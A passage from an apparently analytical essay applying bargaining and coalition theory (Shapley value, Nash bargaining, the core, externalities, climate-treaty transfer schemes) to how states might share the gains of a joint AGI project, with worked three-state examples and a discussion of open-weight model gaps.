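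The bargaining procedure can also determine the weights. Serrano describes a model by Bård Harstad in which each country pledges its own contribution before all of them vote on the full set of pledges. The outcome is a weighted Nash solution, and Harstad used the model to compare the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements.

Theorists can justify very different payments by choosing different bargaining weights. *Nash bargaining solutions for international climate agreements* (Yu, van Ierland and colleagues, 2017) divides the gains from a worldwide climate agreement among 12 regions, with weights based on each of five plausible sources of bargaining power. Over a century, the United States would pay the others about $6.4 trillion in present value if power came from patience and $1.3 trillion if it came from GDP. Brazil would receive $0.8 trillion if power came from the amount of emissions each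 region cut and $7.6 trillion if it came from having little to lose from climate change.

No choice of positive weights stabilises the three-state example, because any positive weight gives the partner more than 10, while every division in the core gives it exactly 10. Weights proportional to the solo worths, for example, would give shares of 75, 12.5 and 12.5. The leader and the chip state would then get 2.5 less than the 90 they could get by leaving together.

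### Threat points and outside options

The calculations so far treat a state's solo worth as its threat point. In Rubinstein's model, this is right only if the state would receive that worth while talks continued or if an event beyond the parties' control ended them. If the state can get it only by walking out for good, it is an outside option, which affects the bargain differently.

Suppose the leader and the chip state are dividing 90, and neither earns anything until they agree or give up. If neither had an alternative, each would get about 45. The chip state could walk out and get 10, but the leader can ignore this threat because 10 is less than the chip state would get by staying. The leader could walk out and get 60, which is more than 45, so its threat is credible. The chip state then has to offer the leader 60, but no more, and keeps 30. Under the outside-option principle, an alternative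 changes the division only if it is worth more than its owner would get without it, and the owner then gets exactly what the alternative is worth.

| Leader and chip state dividing 90 | Leader | Chip state |
|---|---|---|
| Solo worths are the threat point | 70 | 20 |
| Solo worths are outside options | 60 | 30 |

Applying the same idea to all three states gives 60, 20 and 20. The leader gets only its solo worth, and the partner gets more than under either Nash or Shapley.

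For an AGI project, the threat point therefore depends on what states would earn during the negotiations. American companies would presumably go on training models and Taiwan's TSMC would go on selling chips, so most of the solo worths would belong in the threat point. But if the laggards persuaded the leader to freeze its programme before the talks, the leader's 60 would become an outside option, available only if it abandoned the talks, and its share in the three-state example would fall from 66.7 to 60. A leader has good reason to refuse such a freeze, even if it intends to accept the same restrictions in the final treaty.

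The principle depends on when a party can walk out. Binmore and colleagues assume that it can do so only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a chance to keep it from leaving. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a party can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer. This lets it present an offer as final. The model then has several solutions, and the other side believes the threat in some but not in others.

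With three parties, even the basic model no longer gives a single answer. Shaked showed that if each round of delay leaves at least half the value, any division can result from rational bargaining among three players who take turns to propose. A party accepts a bad offer if it expects the others to punish it for refusing. Theorists can recover a single answer by assuming that nobody's behaviour depends on what happened earlier in the talks, but that is a strong assumption to make about diplomats.

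The division also depends on whether the parties negotiate together. In the auction with buyers at 120 and 80, the seller gets about 80 if both buyers hear its offers and can bid against each other. If the seller telephones them one at a time, it gets about 60, as though the lower bidder did not exist. The lower bidder would haggle too, so switching to it is not a credible threat. Faruk Gul studied a third procedure, in which parties meet in random pairs and buy out each other's rights. On average, each ends up with roughly its Shapley value. A chip state that wants to use the partner's rival offer against the leader should therefore prefer a summit to a series of bilateral meetings.

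### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have compared two predictions, split-the-difference and deal-me-out. Split-the-difference, the older method, treats each side's alternative as the threat point, so each side gets its alternative plus half of the remaining gain. Under deal-me-out, the sides divide the total equally unless one of them could do better by leaving, in which case that side gets just enough to stay. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that deal-me-out predicted the results well compared with split-the-difference.

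Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, used a freer setting. They anonymously paired 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students, with a new partner each round. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs the experimenters bought for real money, and could chat and make any offers they liked. Across 12 situations, the experimenters varied how many eggs each side's hens laid, how heavily they taxed the eggs and how many hens each side would get without a deal.

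The most common agreement gave both players the same amount of money. In five of the situations, an equal split left one player worse off than no deal, but a significant fraction of the pairs still agreed to it. They rarely did so when it cost that player 62% or more of its no-deal payoff. In the others, the cost was at most 44%. Deal-me-out came closest to the agreements on average, followed by equal gains over the no-deal payoffs. The Nash solution predicted the agreements poorly, partly because it does not account for differences in the scale of the players' payoffs, while the participants cared about who got more money.

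The experiment is an imperfect test of the outside-option principle because players who ran out of time also got their no-deal payoffs. In theory, that makes those payoffs a threat point that should affect every agreement, but players often ignored them and split the money equally. When money moves freely between states, as in the three-state example, the Nash solution gives each state an equal gain over its no-deal payoff, so deal-me-out's better fit is still evidence against using Nash to predict what bargainers will do.

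Other experiments also found that fallback payoffs matter less than Nash's theory predicts. In a standard two-person split, the theory predicts that raising a player's fallback payoff by 1 will raise that player's share by 0.5. *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) found that people responded only about half as much as predicted, both to their own fallback payoff and to their opponent's. A simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff could explain this, but risk aversion could not.

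*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied players' outside options, the cost of delay, the chance of a breakdown and who went first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and players often wasted part of the available gain. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this.

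These results should encourage laggards, since bargainers with weak alternatives did better than Nash's theory predicts. But the stakes were small (the Paris participants earned about €11 on top of a €7 fee), and the players answered to nobody. An equal three-way split of 100 would leave the leader with 44% less than it could get alone. Some students accepted losses on that scale for the sake of equality, but a US president would be very unlikely to.

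### Should the laggards form a bloc?

Obvious advice for weaker states is to unite before they negotiate with the leader. In the example, the chip state and the partner can make 25 together. If they bargain as one with a leader who can make 60 alone, the two sides have a surplus of 15 to share. With two parties, the Shapley value and Nash bargaining both split the surplus equally, so the bloc gets 32.5 and the leader 67.5.

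If the two bargain separately, their Shapley shares add up to 30.8 and their Nash shares to 33.3. Forming a bloc raises their combined share by 1.7 under Shapley and lowers it by 0.8 under Nash.

Under Nash bargaining, each of the three states gets a third of the surplus. Separately, the chip state and the partner collect two thirds of 20, or 13.3. As a bloc, they secure their own joint gain of 5 before the talks start and then get half of the remaining 15, for a total of 12.5. Their stronger fallback does not make up for giving up one of their two signatures. Forming a bloc would leave them better off only if their joint project were worth more than 26.7.

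John Harsanyi pointed out this joint-bargaining paradox in 1977. Chae and Heidhues later extended Nash's solution to bargaining between groups and found that forming a coalition does not benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. It can benefit them when smaller groups can achieve something without the rest.

Under Shapley, two states gain by forming a bloc whenever the gains of the three possible pairs add up to more than the gain of all three states together. In the example, the pairs gain 20, 5 and 5, and all three states together gain 20. The pairs' total is 10 higher, and the bloc gains a sixth of that difference. When the pairs' total is lower than the gain of all three, the advice fails under Shapley too. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses two players who could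 each make 1 alone. They gain slightly from uniting if they can make 2.5 together, but lose slightly if they can make only 2.

But any pair can form a bloc, including one that contains the leader.

| Pair | Apart, Shapley | Apart, Nash | As a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip state and partner | 30.8 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| Leader and partner | 80.8 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| Leader and chip state | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90 |

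The leader and the chip state are the only pair that gains under both rules, and their bloc leaves the partner with 10. If the partner proposes a laggards' bloc, the leader can make the chip state a competing offer. The leader would get 67.5 if the laggards' bloc formed, so it could offer the chip state up to 22.5 of the 90 the two of them would otherwise share. The partner could match that offer only by giving up its entire gain.

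A bloc does better if each member keeps its own chance to propose. In most models of bargaining between groups, a bloc gets one turn to propose, whatever its size. Vidal-Puga changed this so that a bloc's chance of making the decisive proposal is proportional to its size. With this change, the chip state and the partner in the three-state example would get two thirds of the 15 left to share. Their total would be 35, more than they get apart under either rule, with about 21.3 going to the chip state and about 13.8 to the partner. Laggards that negotiate a common position should therefore try to keep a seat each.

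### Fairness and practical objections

The Shapley value can be defended as fair because it pays states equally for equal contributions, pays nothing to states that contribute nothing, and gives no extra credit for joining early. Critics can reply that a contribution may reflect luck, such as where an important lithography firm happened to develop. The average over joining orders also includes projects that no one would start. In two of the six orders, for example, the chip state and the partner begin building AGI together and the leader joins last.

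Nash's solution reflects a different idea of fairness. If the project needs everyone's consent, nobody has any of the surplus until everybody agrees, so everyone has an equal claim to it. A laggard's government could tell its voters that it had gained as much as the United States. But the equality applies only to what the agreement adds. The leader keeps its lead of 50 over the other two, and a country with a poor fallback gets a small share of the total because it would suffer most without a deal. Binmore and colleagues say their kind of bargaining theory has only peripheral relevance to what makes an agreement just.

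The Shapley value requires much more information than the Nash solution. With three states, it uses the worths of all seven possible coalitions, while Nash uses only the three solo worths and the total. With nine members, Shapley requires 511 figures and Nash requires 10. Negotiators could conceivably agree on ten estimates, but probably not on 511.

Wrong estimates for a few groups can also greatly distort the result. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, studied how to pay creators whose work an AI model uses in its answers. They chose the least core over rules such as the Shapley value because it puts the creators' incentives first, and they tested how sensitive it is to errors. Suppose five of ten participants can produce the whole value without the rest, and an estimator wrongly believes the other five could do so too. The estimate is wrong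 for only about 3% of the possible groups. Yet with the true figures the value can be divided so that nobody has a reason to leave, while with the estimated ones every division appears to give some group less than it could produce alone, by at least half the total value.

States could also distort the figures on purpose. If the leader convinced the others that it could make 70 alone instead of 60, and 80 with the partner instead of 75, its share would rise by 6.7 under Nash and by 4.2 under Shapley, even though the project was worth no more. Nash's rule also encourages waste. With three states, each extra 1 of solo worth raises a state's share by about 0.67, so a government could profit from spending up to 0.67 for each 1 gained on a national programme it intended to abandon once the treaty was signed.

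A state can also gain by making the others' fallbacks worse. Nash (1953) studied this in a later model in which each side commits to a threat before bargaining begins. Suppose the leader could cut off the others' access to its models, lowering each of their fallbacks by 5 and its own by 2. The fallbacks would then be 58, 5 and 5, the surplus would grow from 20 to 32, and the leader's share would rise from 66.7 to 68.7 without it carrying out the threat. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023), a study of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, shows that bargaining from such threats can leave a party worse off than if everyone had pursued their own interests. But Nash's model requires binding threats. If the others doubt that the leader would accept a loss of 2 to punish them, they can ignore the threat.

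Under both rules, adding a member can change the other members' shares. Suppose a fourth state joins that could make 10 alone and adds exactly 10 to any group. The surplus is still 20, but Nash's rule now splits it four ways, so each original member loses 1.7 to the newcomer. Under Shapley, the newcomer gets its 10 and the other shares stay the same. Shapley shares do change when a newcomer duplicates what an existing member offers. If the fourth state were a copy of the partner, and the project needed only one of them, the partner's gain would fall by half, from 1.7 to 0.8.

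Under Nash's rule, a state could gain by dividing itself. If the partner were a federation and sent two delegations, each with a solo worth of 5 and its own right to refuse, the surplus would again be split four ways. Each delegation would get 10, for a total of 20 instead of 16.7.

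## When a group's worth depends on what outsiders do

The calculations of the core, the Shapley value and Nash bargaining have so far used a table that gives each group of states a single number. In that table, the partner is worth 10 on its own, whether or not the leader and the chip state work together. This assumption is implausible for AGI. If the other two built it together, the partner's companies might lose their customers, and its army might no longer be a match for theirs. Or the partner might be able to rent a much better AI than it could have built. Either way, the partner's worth would change even though it had done nothing differently.

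An externality is the effect that a group's formation has on outsiders, positive if they gain and negative if they lose. *Values for Environments with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2016) calls externalities the norm in economic and political life, and gives company mergers, trade agreements and environmental negotiations as examples.

### The partition function

A partition sorts all the states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. Three states have five partitions: all separate, all together, and three in which two states work together and the third stays out. *N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) replaced the single number for each group with one number for each partition that contains the group. The partition function, v(S; P), gives the worth of group S under partition P. If each group's number is the same in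 every partition that contains it, the ordinary table with one number per group is enough.

Here are three versions of the example. Where two states work together, the number after the semicolon is the payoff of the state that stays out.

| How the states are grouped | Original | Rivalry | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate (leader, chip state, partner) | 60, 10, 10 | 60, 10, 10 | 60, 10, 10 |
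| Leader with chip state; partner out | 90; 10 | 90; 2 | 75; 20 |
| Leader with partner; chip state out | 75; 10 | 75; 5 | 70; 25 |
| Chip state with partner; leader out | 25; 60 | 25; 50 | 25; 60 |
| All together | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the rivalry version, a pair makes as much as before, but its cooperation harms the state left out. In the spillover version, some of what a pair creates goes to the state left out. Pairs that include the leader therefore keep less, and the chip state or the partner, when left out, does better than if nobody had cooperated.

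Each figure already accounts for how everyone would behave in that arrangement. For example, if two leading states outside a common project would race each other, their figures include the losses from the race.

This realism requires many more estimates. For Forethought's nine founders, the number rises from 511 to 94,828, because each group needs a separate estimate for every way the other states could sort themselves into groups. Nobody could estimate them all, so any practical use has to focus on a few plausible arrangements.

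### Rivalry: the laggard joins for less

Suppose the other two states carry on together when one leaves. In the rivalry version, the partner would then get only 2 by leaving, so it cannot insist on more than 2. The leader and the chip state can still make 90 without it, so it cannot get more than 10. Its share in the core, previously exactly 10, can now be anything from 2 to 10.

The leader and the chip state also do worse alone than before, but this makes no difference to them because every core division gives them more than they would get alone. The leader gets at least 65 rather than 50, and the chip state at least 15 rather than 5. Only the partner is guaranteed no more than its solo payoff.

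Who gains what the partner loses depends on the initial division. The chip state and the partner can still make 25 together, so the leader cannot get more than 75. If the leader, chip state and partner started with 75, 15 and 10, the partner's loss would go to the chip state, giving 75, 23 and 2. If they started with 65, 25 and 10, the chip state would already be at its limit, so the leader would gain instead, giving 73, 25 and 2.

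A partner that accepts 2 is 8 worse off than if nobody had cooperated. It signs anyway because the leader and the chip state gain 20 by working together, so they are ready to go ahead without it. The partner could try to sign up the chip state first, but those two can make only 25 together. The leader, which would get 50 on its own, could offer the chip state up to 40 of the 90 they would make together.

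So a laggard's willing signature doesn't prove that the project benefits it. It may be paying to avoid something worse.

### Spillover: everyone would rather stay out

In the spillover version, the partner gets 20 by staying out while the leader and the chip state work together. The chip state gets 25 by staying out while the leader and the partner work together, and the leader gets 60 by staying out. These add up to 105, but the project makes only 100, so the core is empty if each state expects the others to carry on without it. The project also fails the test of potential internal stability, which requires its worth to cover the total its members could get by leaving.

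The full project is still the most valuable arrangement. The next best, in which either the chip state or the partner stays out and the other two states form a pair, makes 95 in total. The problem here is that the chip state's and the partner's claims contradict each other. The chip state gets 25 outside only if the partner joins, and the partner gets 20 outside only if the chip state joins. If both stay out, each gets 10. In the earlier examples with empty cores, the problem was that merging destroyed value or that rival pairs kept outbidding one another.

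The likely result is a smaller project with a free rider. The leader and the partner gain nothing by pairing up, since their total is 70 either way. The leader and the chip state would gain 5 together, so they might go ahead, leaving the partner with 20 outside the project. But the leader would want at least 60 of their 75, which leaves the chip state at most 15. The chip state would do better if the partner joined in its place, so it has a reason to delay.

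### What the remaining states would do

All of this assumes that the other two stay together when one leaves, but they might split up instead. What the partner can demand depends on which they do.

| What the partner gets by leaving | Others split up | Others stay together |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 |
| Rivalry | 10 | 2 |
| Spillover | 10 | 20 |

Chander and Tulkens (1994), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, faced this problem with pollution that crosses borders. They assumed that when a group of countries leaves, the others split up and each does the best it can for itself. Under that rule, they proved that the core is not empty by constructing a plan for cutting pollution that no group of countries could improve on by leaving. Game theorists call this version the gamma-core. In the delta-core, which Eric Maskin used in 2003, the remaining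 states stay together. In Robert Aumann's older versions, the remaining states hurt the leavers as much as possible, however much they also hurt themselves.

Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, proves how the two cores compare. With negative externalities every division in the gamma-core is also in the delta-core, because a leaver does worse against a united group. With positive externalities it is the other way round. The example follows this pattern:

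| | Leader | Chip state | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry, others split up | 65 to 75 | 15 to 25 | 10 |
| Rivalry, others stay together | 65 to 75 | 15 to 25 | 2 to 10 |
| Spillover, others split up | 60 to 75 | 10 to 30 | 10 to 25 |
| Spillover, others stay together | no core | no core | no core |

*The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) defends the idea that states that have just lost a member would split up, even though this makes things worse. The defense rests on two assumptions, that states care about where they finally end up and that they can freely merge or separate on the way. In the spillover version, suppose the leader gets 65, the chip state 17 and the partner 18. If the partner leaves to collect its 20, the leader and the chip state have 75 between them instead of 82, so at least one of them is worse off and walks out too. All three are then alone, with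 60 for the leader and 10 for each of the others, and each does better by returning to the original deal. A partner that sees this coming has no reason to leave.

The argument is fragile because it assumes that the leader and the chip state would separate if the partner left. Separating would lose them 5 between them, which they would accept in the hope that the partner would come back. If the partner doubts that they would separate, it still gains by leaving. Rebuilding an AGI project could take years, and the longer it takes, the harder the threat is to believe. The climate agreement that Eyckmans and Tulkens found to be stable depends on the same assumption.

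In the rivalry version, any two states left behind would gain by staying together, so the partner should take the threat of exclusion seriously. In the spillover version, the leader and the chip state would lose 5 by splitting up after the partner left. But the leader and the partner would lose nothing by splitting up after the chip state left, because they make 70 either way. They could therefore credibly promise to split up, for example by writing into the treaty that the project ends if the chip state withdraws. The chip state's claim would then fall from 25 to 10, the three claims would add up to 90 instead of 105, and there would be a core again. In the core, the leader would get 60 to 70, the chip state 10 to 20 and the partner 20 to 25.

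Negotiators who cannot tell what the others believe might look for a division that is safe in every case. Abe (2017), in *Population Monotonic Allocation Schemes for Games with Externalities*, notes that each rule about how the remaining states react has its own core, and that the core for optimists, who expect the best possible reaction, lies inside all the others. A division that no group would leave under that expectation is therefore safe under any other. In the rivalry version, the optimists' core is the original one, with 10 for the partner, so a leader that pays the partner less than 10 is relying on the partner to fear a worse reaction. In the spillover version, no division is safe in every case.

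### A Shapley value for this setting

The ordinary Shapley value needs one worth per group. In *Sharing the surplus* (2004), Macho-Stadler and her co-authors replace each group's several worths with a weighted average over the ways the outsiders could group themselves, then calculate the Shapley value as usual.

Choosing the weights is hard because conditions like Shapley's, even with a stronger version of equal treatment, do not determine them. With three states, a lone state's payoff when the other two are together could be given any fraction of the total weight. One further condition settles the choice. Suppose that in one game a lone state can earn 1 only if the other two are together, and in a second game only if they are apart. Macho-Stadler and colleagues argue that the other two have much the same influence in both games, so they should get the same payoff in both. The fraction must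 then be one half, and in either game the lone state gets 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. An earlier extension by Roger Myerson would give the lone state everything in the first game and nothing in the second.

For n states, a group S with s members gives each partition P the weight

α(S, P) = Π (t − 1)! / (n − s)!,

where the product runs over the outside groups and t is the size of each. Larger outside groups count for more. With four states, a lone state gives a weight of 1/3 to the case where the other three are all together and 1/6 to each of the four other cases.

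The averages for the lone states are 55, 7.5 and 6 in the rivalry version and 60, 17.5 and 15 in the spillover version. Pairs need no averaging, because only one state is left outside and it can only be alone.

| Shapley shares (rounded) | Leader | Chip state | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| Rivalry | 68.6 | 19.8 | 11.6 |
| Spillover | 63.8 | 20.0 | 16.3 |

Under the averaging, rivalry barely changes the partner's share, although in the core it can reduce that share by 8. The averaging counts what each state would lose if isolated, and the leader would lose the most, 10 compared with the partner's 8. The core ignores the leader's potential loss because the leader has better alternatives than going alone. A laggard could use this comparison in negotiations to show that the leader also gains from not facing the others as a bloc.

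The method does not ensure that every state does better by joining. Under the spillover shares, the chip state gets 20 but could get 25 by staying out, and the partner gets 16.3 but could get 20. Macho-Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that they leave strategic behaviour aside, and they suggest that an international court or arbitrator could propose their division. For an AGI project it would be a reasonable first draft, but the states might still need a reason to stay.

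### Which sign fits AGI

Military advantage is the clearest example of rivalry. If two states share an AI that finds weaknesses in other countries' networks or designs better weapons, a third state is less secure than before, even if its capabilities have not changed. Members could also refuse to sell access to outsiders. The short-lived American order against foreign access to Anthropic's models gave other governments some experience of this.

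By contrast, a project that ended a dangerous race would also protect countries that had paid nothing towards it, much as one country's emissions cuts benefit the rest. If this shared safety is the main gain from a joint project, the spillover version is the better guide, and laggards have a good reason to let others do the work.

Outsiders also benefit from commercial access to AI models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot was selling a model close to the frontier for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading models. A country can rent such a model without signing anything, though the seller can stop selling.

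Open-weight models are harder to take away. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The value of these models to a laggard depends on how far they trail the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap from the date on which a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in early November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

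The gap is wider for some of the abilities that matter most to security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, put the average overall gap in the first months of 2026 at four months, but the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a joint project might keep its best systems to itself for a long time.

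How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the use. A health service could run a three-month-old model and hardly notice. The lag might matter a great deal to an army whose opponent has the newest model, or to a country trying to catch up with a project whose AI is speeding up its own research.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that openly available models were already good enough to make it pointless for Anthropic to give a model with strong hacking skills only to selected organisations. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Denying outsiders access to the strongest models therefore still hurts them, though less than if they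 had no alternative.

The same models can also hurt the laggard that relies on them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dangerous biology tasks it was set. A developer cannot enforce safeguards on a model after publishing its weights, so the laggard's enemies can use the same model without them.

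A laggard's supply of open models also depends largely on Beijing, because the best ones are Chinese. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued in August that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but transferring the technology or running it on servers abroad would come under closer oversight. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have already registered to release models openly for use overseas. The proposal would also restrict tools for finding security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If the Chinese releases stopped,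 countries could keep the models they had already downloaded, but the best new open model would be Amazon's, which is about six months behind, compared with three for the best Chinese models. Countries would also still need chips to run it, which most of them lack.

Strictly speaking, open models are an outside option rather than an externality, because they help the partner whether or not the leader and the chip state join forces. They become a positive externality if they follow the frontier at a steady distance, since a joint project that advanced the frontier would then also improve the open models available to outsiders. A project that kept its methods secret could prevent this.

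Members can therefore partly choose whether their project helps or hurts outsiders. Selling cheap access to outsiders brings in money but makes staying out more attractive. Denying access pressures laggards to join, but it loses the members sales and works less well the better the laggards' alternatives are. In the rivalry version, every 1 that open models add to the partner's payoff outside the project raises the least it will accept by 1. If open models raised that payoff from 2 to 8, the partner's share would have to be between 8 and 10. If they raised it above 10, the leader and the chip state would do better to go ahead without the partner, because the 90 they could make as a pair plus the partner's outside payoff would exceed the 100 that all three could make together.

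## Transfers designed to stop members leaving, and what climate simulations show

A state's leaving payoff is what it gets if it leaves a joint project while the others continue. To keep its members, a project could start by paying each of them at least that much.

Economists who study climate treaties have worked since the early 1990s on using such payments to stop countries free-riding on one another's emissions cuts. They have tested them in large models of the world economy, which provides some evidence of how often the payments work.

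### Which groups hold together

In a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues defined a group as stable if it passes two tests. A group is internally stable if no member gains by leaving while the rest stay together, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining.

The result depends on how the group divides its worth, and a bad division can break up a group that a better one would hold. The test of potential internal stability therefore ignores the division and asks only whether the group's worth covers its members' leaving payoffs. If v(S) is the worth of group S and a(i) is the leaving payoff of member i, the condition is

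v(S) ≥ Σ a(i),

where the sum runs over the members of S. If the condition holds, some set of transfers gives every member enough to stay. If it fails, somebody must get less than it could get by leaving, so no transfers among the members can work.

All three tests check one departure at a time, but a division in the core must also satisfy groups that might leave together. The tests also assume that only one group forms and that every state outside it acts alone.

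### Paying each member what it could get by leaving

Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, turn the condition into a rule for dividing the worth. Each member gets its leaving payoff, and the members then share whatever remains:

share of i = a(i) + λ(i) × [v(S) − Σ a(j)].

The weights λ(i) are zero or more and sum to 1. If the leaving payoffs add up to more than the group's worth, the bracketed term is negative and the members share the shortfall instead.

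The formula resembles Nash bargaining with weights but uses a different threat point. Nash's rule, as applied to the three states earlier, starts from what each state would have if nobody cooperated. Here, the starting point is what each state would have if it left and the others continued the project without it, and that amount changes as the group grows.

The weights do not affect which groups are stable, provided that every member's weight is positive. If something remains after the leaving payoffs are covered, every member gets more than it could get by leaving, however small its weight, and if there is a shortfall, every member gets less. An outsider's leaving payoff in the enlarged group is what it has now, so it gains by joining whenever that group would have something left over, and its weight affects only how much it gains. Governments in a stable group could therefore argue about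 the weights on grounds of fairness, population or bargaining power without giving any single state a reason to leave.

The rule also guarantees that at least one stable group exists, though it may be a single state. A single state is internally stable because it has no other members who could leave. If an outsider would gain by joining, the enlarged group has something left over, so it is internally stable too. States can be added this way until no outsider wants to join or none remains, and the resulting group is stable.

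Eyckmans and Finus also argue that, when cooperation benefits outsiders, the rule stabilises the group with the highest total payoff for all states, inside and outside it, among the groups that any transfers could hold together. This requires that admitting a member not lower the combined payoff of the group and the newcomer, a condition their proof leaves out. Suppose three states get nothing when they are all separate. Two of them can make 10 together, which leaves the third with 1. Each of the other two pairs makes nothing but also leaves the outsider with 1. All three together make only 5. Each would get 1 by leaving, so 2 remains to share after covering those payoffs. The third state therefore gains by joining the successful pair, even though the total falls from 11 to 5, and the pair would want the right to refuse it.

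### A four-state example

Eyckmans and Finus illustrate the rule with four states, a, b, c and d, which get nothing if they all act separately. Their example meets the missing condition.

| Group | Worth | Sum of leaving payoffs | Left over | Total for all four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 9 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| a, b and d | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 8.3 |
| a, c and d | 5.3 | 6.3 | −1 | 12.3 |
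| b, c and d | 8 | 9 | −1 | 12.3 |
| All four | 17.7 | 18.7 | −1 | 17.7 |

The four states make the most together, but no transfers can keep all of them in the group. States a, b and c make 9 as a group, and state a could get 3.3 by leaving. The Shapley value gives state a only 2.3, and Nash bargaining with equal weights gives it 3, so it leaves under either rule. The Eyckmans–Finus rule with equal weights gives state a 4.1, state b 3.1 and state c 1.8, and all three stay.

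Under the Shapley value and equal-weight Nash bargaining, no group is stable, because members want to leave every group of three or four and some outsider wants to join every pair. Nash bargaining with one set of unequal weights stabilises a pair, c and d, for a total of 8, or 45.3% of the maximum. The Eyckmans–Finus rule stabilises a, b and c, for a total of 13.3, or 75.5% of the maximum.

The Eyckmans–Finus rule is unfair by the standard of the Shapley value, which gives b and c 3.3 each because they contribute equally to their group. The rule gives c little more than half as much as b because c has less to gain by leaving. It also doesn't ensure that the best group forms. In this example, it makes five groups stable, including the pair of a and d, which has a total of only 5.3. If the states began with that pair, they might not move to a better group.

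### The rule in the three-state example

In the rivalry version of the example, two states that cooperate harm the third. In the spillover version, they help it.

| | Rivalry | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's leaving payoff | 50 | 60 |
| Chip state's leaving payoff | 5 | 25 |
| Partner's leaving payoff | 2 | 20 |
| Sum of leaving payoffs | 57 | 105 |
| Worth of the full project | 100 | 100 |
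| Left over | 43 | −5 |

Under rivalry, transfers can easily stop any one state from leaving. With equal weights, the leader gets 64.3, the chip state 19.3 and the partner 16.3. Eyckmans and Finus show that when cooperation harms outsiders and merging never loses value, the full project is the only stable group. In this example, the partner would have 2 if the other two formed a pair without it, and could have 2 plus a share of the 43 surplus by joining them.

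But this division fails if two states can leave together. The leader and the chip state get 83.7 between them but could make 90 as a pair, so they would gain by leaving the partner out. To keep them in, the weights must give the partner no more than 8 of the 43 left over. If the leader got 20 of that 43, the chip state 17 and the partner 6, the total shares would be 70, 22 and 8, and no state or pair could do better by leaving.

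In the spillover version, the project produces 5 less than the three members' combined leaving payoffs, so transfers among them cannot keep them all in. Transfers can still keep the leader and the chip state together, because those two produce 5 more by cooperating than their combined leaving payoffs, but the partner would stay outside.

### Five climate models

*The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions* (Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues, 2015) applies the same tests to five computer models that link the world economy to the climate. The models divide the world into between 6 and 13 regions and cover 95 to 330 years. For each group of regions, a model calculates every region's payoff if the members cut emissions to maximise their joint welfare while each outsider maximises its own. Repeating the calculation without a given member gives that member's payoff from leaving. One model,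 WITCH, describes the energy system in such detail that the researchers could test only seven selected groups.

Each group's score was its improvement in world welfare over no cooperation, divided by the improvement that full cooperation would bring. In the spillover version of the three-state example, the states make 80 apart and 100 together, so a pair that raises the total to 95 scores 75%.

| Model | Regions | Internally stable groups without transfers | Groups that transfers could make internally stable | Largest such group, without and with transfers | Most of the welfare gap closed, without and with transfers |
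|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 11 | 54 | 481 | 4, 6 | 24%, 47% |
| STACO | 12 | 23 | 2,130 | 2, 9 | 7%, 68% |
| CWS | 6 | 5 | 55 | 2, 6 | 77%, 100% |
| WITCH (7 groups tested) | 13 | 1 | 5 | 2, 4 | 5%, 38% |
| RICE | 6 | 3 | 7 | 2, 2 | 6%, 11% |

Without transfers, internally stable groups are small, and most are not externally stable. Four of the models have exactly one group that is both, and RICE has none. Transfers make the biggest difference in STACO, where the number of internally stable groups rises from 23 to 2,130, or 52% of all possible groups. In STACO, the best group that transfers can hold together is also externally stable, because admitting a member never lowers the combined payoff.

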